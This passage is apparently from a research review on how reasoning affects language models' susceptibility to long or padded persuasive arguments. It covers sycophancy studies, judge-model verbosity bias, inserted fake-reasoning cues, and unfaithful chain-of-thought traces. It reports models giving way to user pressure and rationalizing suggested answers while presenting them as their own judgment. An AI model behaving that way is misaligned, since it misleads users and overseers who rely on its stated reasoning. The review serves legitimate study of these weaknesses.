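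Adding reasoning to a rebuttal mainly made the models more willing to switch answers, whether or not they should have. Full rebuttals changed 66.4% of wrong answers and 45.2% of right ones, while the answer alone changed 31.7% and 16.4%. The gap grew from 15 to 21 percentage points, but the models' ability to tell good rebuttals from bad ones hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the average rates imply a sensitivity of 0.50 for the answer alone and 0.54 for the full rebuttal.

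The quality of the reasoning did have some influence. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements out of 25 points. When a model changed its answer, the rebuttal had scored 0.89 points higher than the original answer on average. When it kept its answer, the original had scored 2.58 points higher. They did not control for length, and a language model may give longer reasoning higher scores.

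The phrasing of a rebuttal mattered even more than its depth. A bare "The answer should be C" succeeded in 84.5% of cases, far more often than the full rebuttal. It also beat the answer-only version by 60 percentage points, though that version contains the same information but asks the model to assess it alongside its earlier analysis. An experiment on length therefore has to keep tone fixed too. If a padded argument sounds more hesitant than the short one, the hesitancy could hide the effect of the padding.

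### Longer arguments from peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model read the opinions of five peers and then gave a final answer. The researchers varied the length of one peer's argument for a wrong answer from one sentence to three paragraphs. This experiment used the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, both chat models, which were prompted not to explain their answers.

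The largest effects came from BBQ, a test of social bias, on questions whose text contains the answer. As the wrong argument grew from about 55 words to about 250, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions about race and ethnicity. The 7B model's accuracy fell only about 3 points in each category. When the text did not contain the answer, so that "unknown" was correct, length made almost no difference to the 14B model's accuracy.

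On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the effects were small. In the humanities group, which covers law, philosophy and history, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.7%, a difference of one question out of 300. One long argument may have less influence when four other peers also give opinions. The peer also wrote each version separately, so its three paragraphs could contain claims that its single sentence lacked.

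Ko and colleagues tested a reasoning model, o4-mini, but varied only the number of peers defending the wrong answer. When all five peers defended it, o4-mini was right on 58.2% of the gender questions whose text contained the answer, while GPT-4o was right on 38.8%. When the text did not settle the answer, the two models scored 21.5% and 16.7%. The results for race and ethnicity were similar. Deliberation may help most when a model can check the peers' claims against the text, which a moral dilemma usually doesn't allow. However, the comparison is between two different models, and adding peers is not the same as lengthening an argument.

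Persuasion does not always rise steadily with length. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) had models judge debates in which one side gave a persuasive but incorrect answer, with arguments of 30 to 300 words. Most models were least likely to make a confident mistake when the arguments were 90 to 120 words long. With longer arguments, Mistral 7B made confident mistakes more often, Phi-4 14B's rate changed little, and two other models' rates rose again by 300 words. An experiment that tested only 40-word and 400-word arguments could miss a pattern like this.

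### Short challenges to reasoning models

There is better evidence that reasoning models resist pressure in general. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on factual questions. After a model answered correctly, it faced eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. Eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 kept its answer through all eight challenges on 545 of 578 questions. Claude 4.5, the exception, did so on 317 of 664.

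Every challenge was a sentence or two long, so the study can't show how these models respond to length. The comparison with GPT-4o also can't separate the effect of deliberation from the effects of years of other changes in training. But the study does reveal a practical problem for a future experiment, which is that if short messages almost never move a model like GPT-5.1 on those questions, longer ones can hardly move it less.

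### Hard legal questions

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models on legal questions without agreed answers, using 15 cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. They compared ten pairs of models or settings, each with one member that deliberated more. Some pairs differed only in thinking mode or thinking budget, while others were sibling models. All the models, including the chat models, could write out their reasoning before naming the winning party on the last line.

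In one test, each model decided a case without hearing any arguments and then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the other side. Suttle and Lillis measured how often the model changed its decision when the prompt included its earlier answer, how often it did so when the prompt left that answer out, and how often it did so both times. The version that deliberated more was less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons across these measures. This advantage is weak, especially because the third measure overlaps with the other two. Qwen3-32B, for example, changed its decision more often with thinking on (93%) than off (81%) when the prompt left out its earlier answer.

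Perhaps thinking mode helps less when the chat model can also reason in its reply. That could explain the contrast with the one-letter experiments, but so could a difference between legal and factual questions.

A second test comes close to the missing experiment, but it counts arguments instead of words. The models decided cases after reading one submission from each side, and Suttle and Lillis estimated how the number of arguments in a submission affected its chance of winning. The estimates show no general tendency for deliberation to weaken this effect. In six pairs the effect was more positive for the version that deliberated more, and in four it was less positive, but most of the differences were small. For Qwen3-32B, each extra argument multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.39 whether thinking was on or off. The factor was 1.17 for DeepSeek's chat model and 1.08 for its reasoning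 model. Gemini 3 Pro favored submissions with fewer arguments at both thinking budgets.

Model family thus mattered more than the amount of deliberation. But the number of arguments depended partly on which model wrote the submission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 arguments, and the other three writers averaged between 3.5 and 3.8. A judge biased against Claude's style would therefore seem biased against long lists of arguments. Responding to extra arguments is also not necessarily a mistake. Padding the same submissions without adding arguments, and showing them to the same ten pairs, would test the effect of length directly.

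## Judge models that compare long answers with short ones

In the judging experiments, unlike the persuasion experiments, the same model reads a padded text with thinking mode on and off. A judge model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use such models to evaluate other models, so researchers have studied closely what distorts their verdicts. One known distortion is verbosity bias, a preference for the longer answer when its extra length adds no quality.

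### One judge with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. For the length test, they had another model make the worse answer wordier. They used only items with verifiable answers, which fell into two of RewardBench's four categories, Chat Hard (where the differences between answers are often subtle) and Reasoning. Qwen3-4B averaged 73.86 across the two categories without thinking and 83.48 with it.

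Jayarao and colleagues call this score consistency in their text and accuracy in the caption of the results, so it is unclear what it measures. Consistency would be the share of verdicts that stay the same after the padding, whether right or wrong. Accuracy would be the share of padded pairs on which the judge picks the better answer.

Their scores for other biases are probably consistency. On ordinary Chat Hard pairs, the judge without thinking picked the better answer only 60% of the time, yet it scored between 73 and 86 in all five of the other bias tests. Telling a judge that 90% of people prefer one answer, for example, is unlikely to have raised its accuracy by 19 points. The verbosity scores are harder to classify:

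| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard, accuracy on ordinary pairs | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Chat Hard, score on padded pairs | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning, accuracy on ordinary pairs | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Reasoning, score on padded pairs | 88.3 | 95.1 |

If the padded scores measure accuracy, the results count against the claim that thinking protects a judge from length bias. Thinking would raise accuracy by about 19 points on ordinary pairs but only 10 on padded ones. With padding, the thinking judge's accuracy would fall by 4 points on average, while accuracy without thinking would rise by 5. These differences are rough because the padded pairs came from a smaller sample.

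If the scores are consistency, they mix the effect of padding with the ordinary randomness of a model's answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove this randomness by sending each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is

$$E = CR - RR$$

where *CR* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and *RR* is the share that stay the same when the prompt is altered. Suppose that Qwen3-4B repeated its own verdict 84% of the time without thinking and 94% of the time with it. These rates are invented, but with them the excess would be about 10 points in both modes. Thinking would have made the judge steadier without making it any less sensitive to padding.

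### Length in particular, or judging in general

Thinking raised the verbosity score by about 10 points, compared with an average of about 5 for the other biases. That might suggest a special benefit against length. But the averages for the other biases include RewardBench's easier categories, Chat and Safety, where the judge already scored around 90 or higher without thinking and had little room to improve. On Chat Hard and Reasoning alone, the averages are:

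| What changed in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 74.6 | 88.2 | 13.6 | 54% |
| A group identity for one answer's author | 81.7 | 91.7 | 10.1 | 55% |
| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 | 9.6 | 37% |
| An irrelevant sentence about an author | 84.3 | 92.8 | 8.6 | 54% |
| A claim that most people prefer one answer | 81.8 | 90.0 | 8.1 | 45% |
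| A well-known name for one answer's author | 86.1 | 90.2 | 4.1 | 29% |

The gain against padding ranks third of the six in points and fifth as a share of the failures that thinking could have removed. The simplest explanation is that thinking makes this model a better judge, so most irrelevant features, including length, affect its judgments less. The judge was right only with thinking for 22.5% of ordinary Chat Hard pairs and right only without it for 4%.

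One difference between the scores suggests a more specific effect. The gain against padding was 12.4 points on Chat Hard, the largest of the six, and 6.8 points on Reasoning, the smallest. Moral arguments are probably more like the subtle comparisons in Chat Hard than like problems with a definite solution. But these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the scores may not all measure the same thing.

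Another weakness of the design is that a judge biased against long answers would do well, because only the worse answer was padded. In the racehorse trial, such a judge would penalize length rather than discount it, rejecting the 400-word argument more often than the 40-word one even when the argument was valid.

### Factual items and matters of preference

Jayarao and colleagues used items with verifiable answers, which moral disputes rarely have. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on both factual and preference items. The factual items were multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and the preference items were pairs of answers that people had already ranked. The study includes two sibling pairs: DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 with a version of it "distilled" from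 R1, meaning trained on R1's output.

None of the tests varied length, but one came close by adding an irrelevant sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend." On one set of preference items, attaching such a sentence to the better answer lowered V3's accuracy by 30 points and R1's by 12. Llama lost 20 points and its distilled version lost 4. On the factual items, R1 never lost more than 4 points. Both reasoning models were better at ignoring the irrelevant text than their chat counterparts, as the filter prediction implies. However, a remark about hiking is much easier to recognize as irrelevant than a fluent restatement of a premise.

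R1's advantage on factual items was clearest when Wang and colleagues attached a false expert endorsement to a wrong answer. R1 lost 11 points of accuracy on average, compared with 22 for V3. But the distilled model lost 20 points and Llama lost 14, so learning to write traces like R1's was not enough to make a model as resistant as R1. R1 also answered far more questions correctly before the endorsement was added (94% in mathematics, compared with 60% for V3), and a model that can work out the answer relies less on an expert.

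A judge has less to check on preference items than on factual ones. When the prompt included a false statement that most people favored the worse answer, R1's accuracy on one preference set fell from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than chat models on such items. However, each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its chat sibling. Across the four preference sets, R1 lost about 21 points on average and V3 about 33, while the distilled model lost 28 and Llama 37. The two groups look alike partly because GPT-4o, a chat model from a different developer, lost only 7. Deliberation may therefore have helped, but both reasoning models were still far more vulnerable on preference items than on factual ones, where R1 lost about 2 points.

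Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning traces. In the cases they describe, the model first evaluates the answers itself, then notices that the supposed majority disagrees. It then revises its standards until the majority's choice looks better, while still presenting the judgment as its own. In the hiking example, the model tries to make sense of the remark instead of ignoring it, and ends up choosing the wrong answer. These cases show that a model can write at length about an irrelevant feature without discounting it, but because they were selected, they can't show how often this happens.

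### Text that looks like reasoning

DeepSeek's judges tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were treating the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as its conclusion, because long reasoning usually leads up to a final answer in their training data. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase contains no information about either answer, yet it pushed the models further toward the second one. V3 showed the effect too, which the researchers attribute to training data the DeepSeek models share.

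The same group, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), then tested 17 models in *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They always put the wrong answer second and inserted short cues such as "Let me think" before it. Accuracy fell by as much as 10 to 15 points on the most vulnerable preference items, and usually by 2 to 9 on factual ones. The reasoning model o1 dropped from 79% to 65% on preference items. Chat models kept their original verdict about 10 points more often than reasoning models did. However, the researchers did not subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated, so part of this gap may be random.

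This suggests a way for length to persuade a reasoning model *more* than a chat model. The reasoning traces rewarded in training are often long, with restatements, doubts and second looks, so a model may learn to trust conclusions that follow a lot of such text. A padded argument can resemble one of these traces. The long racehorse message, for example, opens with remarks on how hard such choices are, goes over each premise again and then reaches a verdict. If the model treats the message as deliberation already done, it will treat a longer message as more deliberation.

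Another test in the follow-up study counts against this account. After both answers, Wang and colleagues added a comment supporting the wrong one, in one of three forms. The shallow form was a brief assertion, such as that most experts agree. The deep form gave several steps of bad reasoning, and the reflective form described first preferring the right answer and then changing one's mind. The brief assertion did the most harm, although it should have done the least if models gave credit for the amount of apparent reasoning. On preference items, reasoning models kept their original verdict 40% of the time after the brief assertion and 60% of the time after the reflective comment.

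But the comments differed in more than length. The example of a brief assertion cites expert opinion, which can sway judges by itself, and the longer comments contained specific mistakes that the models could find. The reflective comment also mentioned the case for the right answer. A cleaner experiment would keep the premises of a moral argument fixed and pad it with either descriptive filler or an equal length of hesitation and second thoughts. If reasoning models copy the form of deliberation, the hesitation should persuade them more than the filler.

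### Why measurements from 2026 disagree

Newer studies disagree about whether judges still prefer long answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and expanded answers a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

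Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 existing comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from different models. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. All 21 values were below 0.011. Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Bias score (Soumik) | Correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
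|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

By Soumik's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in 20 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in 6 more pairs than the longer one, a difference that could be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. By the other measure, neither model responds to length.

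Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the two studies compare. Soumik's pairs differ in length and little else, so a small preference for length can decide the verdict. In natural pairs, one answer may be wrong or miss the point, and length may matter only when the two are close in quality. A correlation also doesn't hold quality fixed, so if the longer answers in a set were slightly worse on average, a preference for length and a preference for quality could cancel out.

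Still, the correlations are suspiciously small. With about 2,400 pairs, even an unbiased judge would typically show a correlation of 0.015 to 0.02 in either direction by chance, but 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges read the same pairs, so their errors would be similar, but that hardly explains why so many values are this close to zero. The calculation may have canceled the effect. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and if they did not reverse the length difference along with the answers, the two halves of the data would offset each other. Their result is therefore weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared, and they warn against generalizing it beyond their prompt and measure.

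It also provides no evidence about deliberation, because Norman and colleagues turned thinking off or minimized it wherever they could. They limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 thinking tokens and ran Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking.

Soumik's measure suits the length question better, though "elaboration" is not quite the same as padding, because some readers may reasonably prefer an answer that explains the same facts more fully. As a check, Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges identified the complete version at least 88% of the time, so the models that preferred unexpanded answers were not just choosing the shorter answer.

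Soumik also tried a prompt that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% on a test in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, and it weakened two judges' preference for answers with headings and lists over plain prose. But neither this prompt nor any other strategy reduced verbosity bias across all the models. Again, deliberation seems to have improved judgment in general without specifically correcting for length.

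### Judges that now penalize padding

The most recent evidence suggests that the usual bias has reversed in some models. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They ran the test with the worse answer padded, as Jayarao and colleagues had, and then with the better answer padded. They instructed every judge to ignore length.

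For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, padding the worse answer changed 0 to 3 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when the comparison was repeated. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19. These judges penalize length, but a study that padded only worse answers would have found almost no effect.

Some of those changes may be correct, because the better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. A moral experiment would have the same problem if researchers asked which argument was *better*. It would matter less if they asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, since padding doesn't change that.

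Lukassen and colleagues did not vary thinking mode, but they included eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer in a single pass and write no text. The other judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Across the bias tests as a whole, the typed models were more biased than the 2026 judges that wrote explanations. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the 2026 judges rarely did. Some of the typed models are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. This fits the idea that writing before a verdict helps, but retraining a model to output probabilities also changes it in other ways.

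### Long arguments in debates

Length can affect a verdict by making an argument harder to evaluate, even if it doesn't make the argument more attractive. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using debates from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various positions. Four chat models ranked the arguments in each of 19 debates, which averaged 13 arguments each. The researchers compared these rankings with a formal ranking that starts every argument at the same strength, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. Stronger supporting and attacking arguments have a larger effect.

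They then divided the arguments into four groups by length and calculated how well the rankings agreed within each group. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Instructions | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rank them after seeing three examples | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Reason step by step | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
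| Reason step by step, with three worked examples | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The models ranked long arguments almost as well as short ones when given worked examples of the reasoning. Telling them to reason step by step without examples lowered agreement on the shortest and longest arguments, so the benefit came from showing them how to analyze a debate. A reasoning model may likewise deliberate without using such a method. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on these debates than all four chat models, but it often broke the required answer format, which makes its result hard to interpret.

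These figures measure agreement with the formula, not a preference for length, because a model could rank long arguments badly by placing them too high or too low. The formula also ignores how convincing an argument is in itself, so a sound argument that nobody supported would rank below a weak one with several supporters. Each group has only about 60 arguments, so small differences between the columns mean little.

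### Choosing an answer and changing one's mind

A judge model compares two texts that it didn't write. In the racehorse trial, a user instead argues against a verdict the model has already given. Kim and Khashabi tested whether this difference matters by presenting the same argument both ways. The chat models in their study accepted the argument more often when a user raised it as a rebuttal than when both answers appeared side by side.

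Judging experiments therefore probably understate how readily models give way to users. It is unclear whether they also understate the length effect, since a user's disagreement could raise acceptance of short and long arguments equally. The effect of disagreement could also depend on whether the model thinks before answering, if thinking helps it compare two answers but does less to stop it from agreeing with the user.

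A judge can also notice padding more easily than a model that receives only the long argument, because it can see that a 40-word version makes the same points as the 400-word one. The judge may mark the long version down for repetition while still accepting its conclusion that the man may give the money to the hospital. A persuasion trial measures only whether the model accepts the conclusion, so models that penalize padding as judges could still find a padded argument more persuasive.

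## How deliberation can rationalize the argument it was shown

The persuasion and judging experiments mostly score a model's final answer. Reasoning traces show some of what happens before that answer. In one published trace, the model bases a wrong answer almost entirely on the message it has just read.

### The influenza trace

Zhao and colleagues print this trace as an example from their factual trials. The question is which animals gave rise to most influenza pandemics, and the options are pigs, wild birds, bats and humans. They count pigs, option A, as the correct answer. The persuader argued for humans in four numbered points, ending with the claim that sustained transmission between people defines a pandemic.

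The target's trace is eleven sentences long. It starts with the question and the options, then restates the message's argument that viruses often begin in animals but a pandemic requires adaptation to humans, as with H1N1. The model then adopts the message's framing, writing that the key point is the virus's adaptation to humans, "not just where it originated", although the question was only about where the viruses originated.

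From then on, the model stops using the knowledge that had let it answer correctly without the message. The trace mentions that the original host may have been a bird or a pig, but treats this as a side issue and never compares the animals. It concludes that "the answer they're going with is D", and the model submits the persuader's choice as its own.

In the racehorse trial, the model would begin the same process by summarizing the user's premises about disappointment and trust. It would then accept that the only issue is who gets hurt. It would stop mentioning that the man gave his word, which was the reason for its first verdict, and conclude that he may give the money to the hospital.

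However, a bad trace is not necessarily a rationalization. The influenza trace attributes the argument to the persuader, so a poor argument may have convinced the model. It would be a rationalization if something else had determined the answer, such as the message's length or the mere fact that another participant chose D. Showing the model the same four points in fewer words, or the letter D with no reasons, would help distinguish these possibilities. A single selected example also can't show how often traces go wrong in this way.

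### More material to restate

A long argument might contribute to this process by giving the model more to restate. The 400-word racehorse message states each premise three times. If the model summarizes it point by point, the trace may do the same. Each premise would then appear six times before the verdict, while the objection that the man gave his word may appear only once.

No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis. The model might instead reduce both versions to the same three claims, as the filter prediction implies. Counting the sentences that restate the message in the traces for each version would show which happens. Restatement can't be the only way length makes a message more persuasive, because blank padding, which contains nothing to restate, swayed Zhao and colleagues' chat model.

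### Reasoning about a bare opinion

Rationalization is easier to identify when a model is shown a bare opinion rather than an argument, because the opinion contains no reasons. If the model switches to the suggested answer and justifies the switch, it must have produced the justification itself. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* with about 3,000 questions that have correct answers and about 3,000 that don't, 44% of which were everyday moral dilemmas.

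Six models first answered each question without any suggestion. They then saw it again with a different answer suggested by either the user or a Stanford professor, and replied either directly or after reasoning step by step. On factual questions that a model had originally answered correctly, reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, adopted the user's wrong answer in 38% of cases when it replied directly and 8% when it reasoned first. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% when it reasoned first.

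The models gave way more often on questions without correct answers, where the benefit of reasoning also depended on who made the suggestion. Feng and colleagues' counts of individual cases give these rates of sycophancy:

| Model | User, direct | User, reasoned | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 46% | 89% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 21% | 64% | 31% |
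| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 38% | 65% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 20% | 92% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 13% | 82% | 71% |

Reasoning helped five of the models resist the professor. But it made three of them more likely to side with the user, whose role is closer than the professor's to that of the user in the racehorse trial. The only reasoning model, o3-mini, sided with the user half as often when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But it deliberates before answering either way, so this doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation.

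Some of the increases may not be sycophancy. The baseline prompts asked for a direct reply. Most of these questions offer two options, and the user always suggests the one the model didn't choose at baseline. If reasoning alone changed the model's answer on those questions, the change would still count as sycophancy.

Reasoning can also lower the rate just by spreading the answers across other options. Llama 3.1 chose an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one 4% to 5% of the time when it replied directly, but 31% to 37% of the time when it reasoned first. Feng and colleagues interpret this as independent reasoning, but it could also mean that the model's answers became less stable.

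The researchers had GPT-4o classify the flaws in traces that ended with the suggested answer, to study the sycophancy that remained. On factual questions, the most common flaw was a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning. The steps supported a different answer or none, but the last line gave the suggested one. Some traces also contained invented facts or false arithmetic.

On questions without correct answers, the typical flaw was one-sided reasoning. In one dilemma, a novelist is disturbed that he enjoys writing torture scenes, and the user thinks he should stop. Qwen2.5 lists five considerations, including his mental health and the effect on readers, and almost all of them favor stopping. Each sounds reasonable, so a reader who saw only the trace would have little reason to suspect that the user's opinion had influenced it.

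However, GPT-4o classified flaws only in traces that ended with the suggested answer, so the results can't show that these traces were more one-sided than traces in which the model rejected that answer. A model may argue one-sidedly for whatever answer it chooses, with or without pressure from a user.

### When the conclusion forms

If a model's conclusion is already fixed when deliberation starts, the trace can only justify it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this happens or whether the conclusion forms during deliberation, which could then still correct it.

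Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, searched for the sentences at which a trace commits to the user's view. A user chats with the model about a topic, often sharing a personal story, and then suggests a wrong answer to a science exam question. The four small reasoning models could usually answer these questions without such pressure. For each sentence in a trace, Duszenko had the model finish the trace 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The importance of sentence *k* is

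$$\text{Imp}(k) = A_{k-1} - A_k$$

where *A* is the share of completions that reach the correct answer and the subscript is the number of sentences kept. A sycophantic anchor is a sentence that lowers this share by at least 50 percentage points.

In one trace about the boundaries of tectonic plates, the model at first favored the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it referred to the user's story of a tsunami that destroyed a family village and began leaning toward the user's answer, tidal waves and sedimentation. In the model that Duszenko studied most closely, 87% of sycophantic traces contained an anchor, and anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through. About 41% of the anchors were false rationalizations (plausible but incorrect reasoning). In another 22%, the model treated the user's suggestion as a requirement to satisfy.

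The number of anchors suggests that traces don't always commit at a single moment. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in 509 traces, or nearly three per trace, and only 101 of the traces ended with the wrong answer. A trace can't lose 50 points more than twice unless it regains some in between, so some traces must have swung back and forth.

Duszenko also trained probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes for each token). Just before the trace began, the probes were right 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. At the anchor they were right 73% to 78% of the time. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and is not determined by the prompt.

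Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found more evidence of an early commitment. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer. They kept only traces that didn't mention the hint. Before the trace began, their probes could already pick out motivated responses with an AUC of 65% to 82%. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random motivated response above a random other one, so 50% is guessing.)

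A probe used before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the entire trace, at distinguishing motivated responses from those in which the model being tested would have chosen the hinted answer anyway.

The two studies' results are closer than they look. If the probe scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 65% to 82% corresponds to 61% to 74% accuracy, which overlaps with Duszenko's range. Both studies therefore suggest that the prompt partly predicts the outcome, but that much is still undecided when the trace begins.

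A probe may also predict an outcome that the model hasn't settled on. Feng and colleagues found that models give way more often on questions they would have answered incorrectly, so a probe might succeed by detecting that a question is difficult for the model. Duszenko removed most of this clue by using only questions the models could usually answer, which may explain why the probes in that study did slightly worse.

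Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the hint through the reasoning traces of Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. In one set of questions, a probe of the model's activations could identify the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could usually recover the hint even when the model rejected it, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer.

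Feng and colleagues read the activations of three chat models at regular points along each reasoning trace. The activations leaned toward the suggestion before the models wrote anything, and this leaning grew or reversed during the reasoning. Part of that pattern follows from how the researchers grouped the traces. If a group contains only cases where the direct and reasoned answers differ, its traces will start near one answer and end near the other.

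The strength of a model's original view also matters. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured this strength from the probabilities that three small chat models gave each option before reasoning. When Mistral-7B strongly favored one answer to a commonsense question, it tended to write shorter reasoning, say less about why the other options were wrong, and keep its answer.

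Wan and colleagues then gave models another model's reasoning for a different answer. OLMo2-7B followed this reasoning on 50% of commonsense questions when its own preference was strong and 78% when it was weak. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 51% and 83%. Not following the supplied reasoning wasn't always a mistake, because it could be wrong.

This kind of rationalization makes the model less likely to change its first verdict in response to the message. If moral verdicts work the same way, padding will be most able to change the verdict on dilemmas where the model's confidence is low. An experiment on length should therefore record the model's confidence in its first verdict, because turning on thinking mode may change that confidence as well as the verdict.

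### Traces that criticize an argument's length

Suppose a model writes in its trace that the 400-word racehorse message is repetitive and that it will consider only the premises, then accepts the conclusion. Length may still have influenced the model, because the trace shows only that the model can describe the message accurately. Length mattered if the model would have reached a different conclusion from the 40-word version.

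There are good reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they are related. In one experiment the paper reviews, an answer planted in the prompt influenced the models' answers, but their explanations mentioned this only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the judging experiments, R1's explanations similarly presented the majority's choice as R1's own judgment.

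Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would give 4.

An influence that goes unmentioned in a reasoning trace wasn't necessarily decisive. When reasoning led the models in Feng and colleagues' study to drop a suggestion, they usually didn't mention it in the trace or give the suggested option extra attention there. The trace of a model that resisted a suggestion can therefore look like the trace of one that rationalized following it.

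The length effect shows whether length matters overall, but not whether it affects the answer through the reasoning in the trace. The calculation has to include every trial, not just those in which the trace criticizes length, because a trace is unlikely to criticize the length of a 40-word message.

An experimenter could also delete the sentence that criticizes length and let the model continue from there. If the verdicts stay the same, the criticism probably had little effect. But Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself. If the verdicts change, the unnatural text may be the cause.

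*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more informative method, called transplant resampling. The researchers collected traces that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B wrote after seeing a hint, choosing ones that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. They then gave the model the same question *without* the hint, followed by each partial trace, and had it finish the trace 100 times. If the hinted answer becomes more common as the partial trace gets longer, the trace carries the hint's influence.

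The same method could be used to study length. An experimenter would collect traces written in response to the short and long racehorse messages, then pair each trace with each message. These invented persuasion rates show how the results might look:

| Message in the prompt | Trace written for the short version | Trace written for the long version |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 32% |
| Long | 23% | 35% |

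The full length effect is 15 points, from 20% to 35%. Giving the model the long version's trace with only the short message in the prompt accounts for 12 of those points, so most of the effect would come through deliberation. If the two columns were equal, length would be affecting the final verdict by some route other than the trace.

This test works best with traces that don't mention length, because a complaint about repetition would make no sense after a 40-word message. For traces that do, researchers could try changing the activations that represent length to see whether the verdict changes. Barez and colleagues note that such methods are resource-intensive and can have unintended effects, because a model spreads its computation across many components.

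### Rationalization alongside a net benefit

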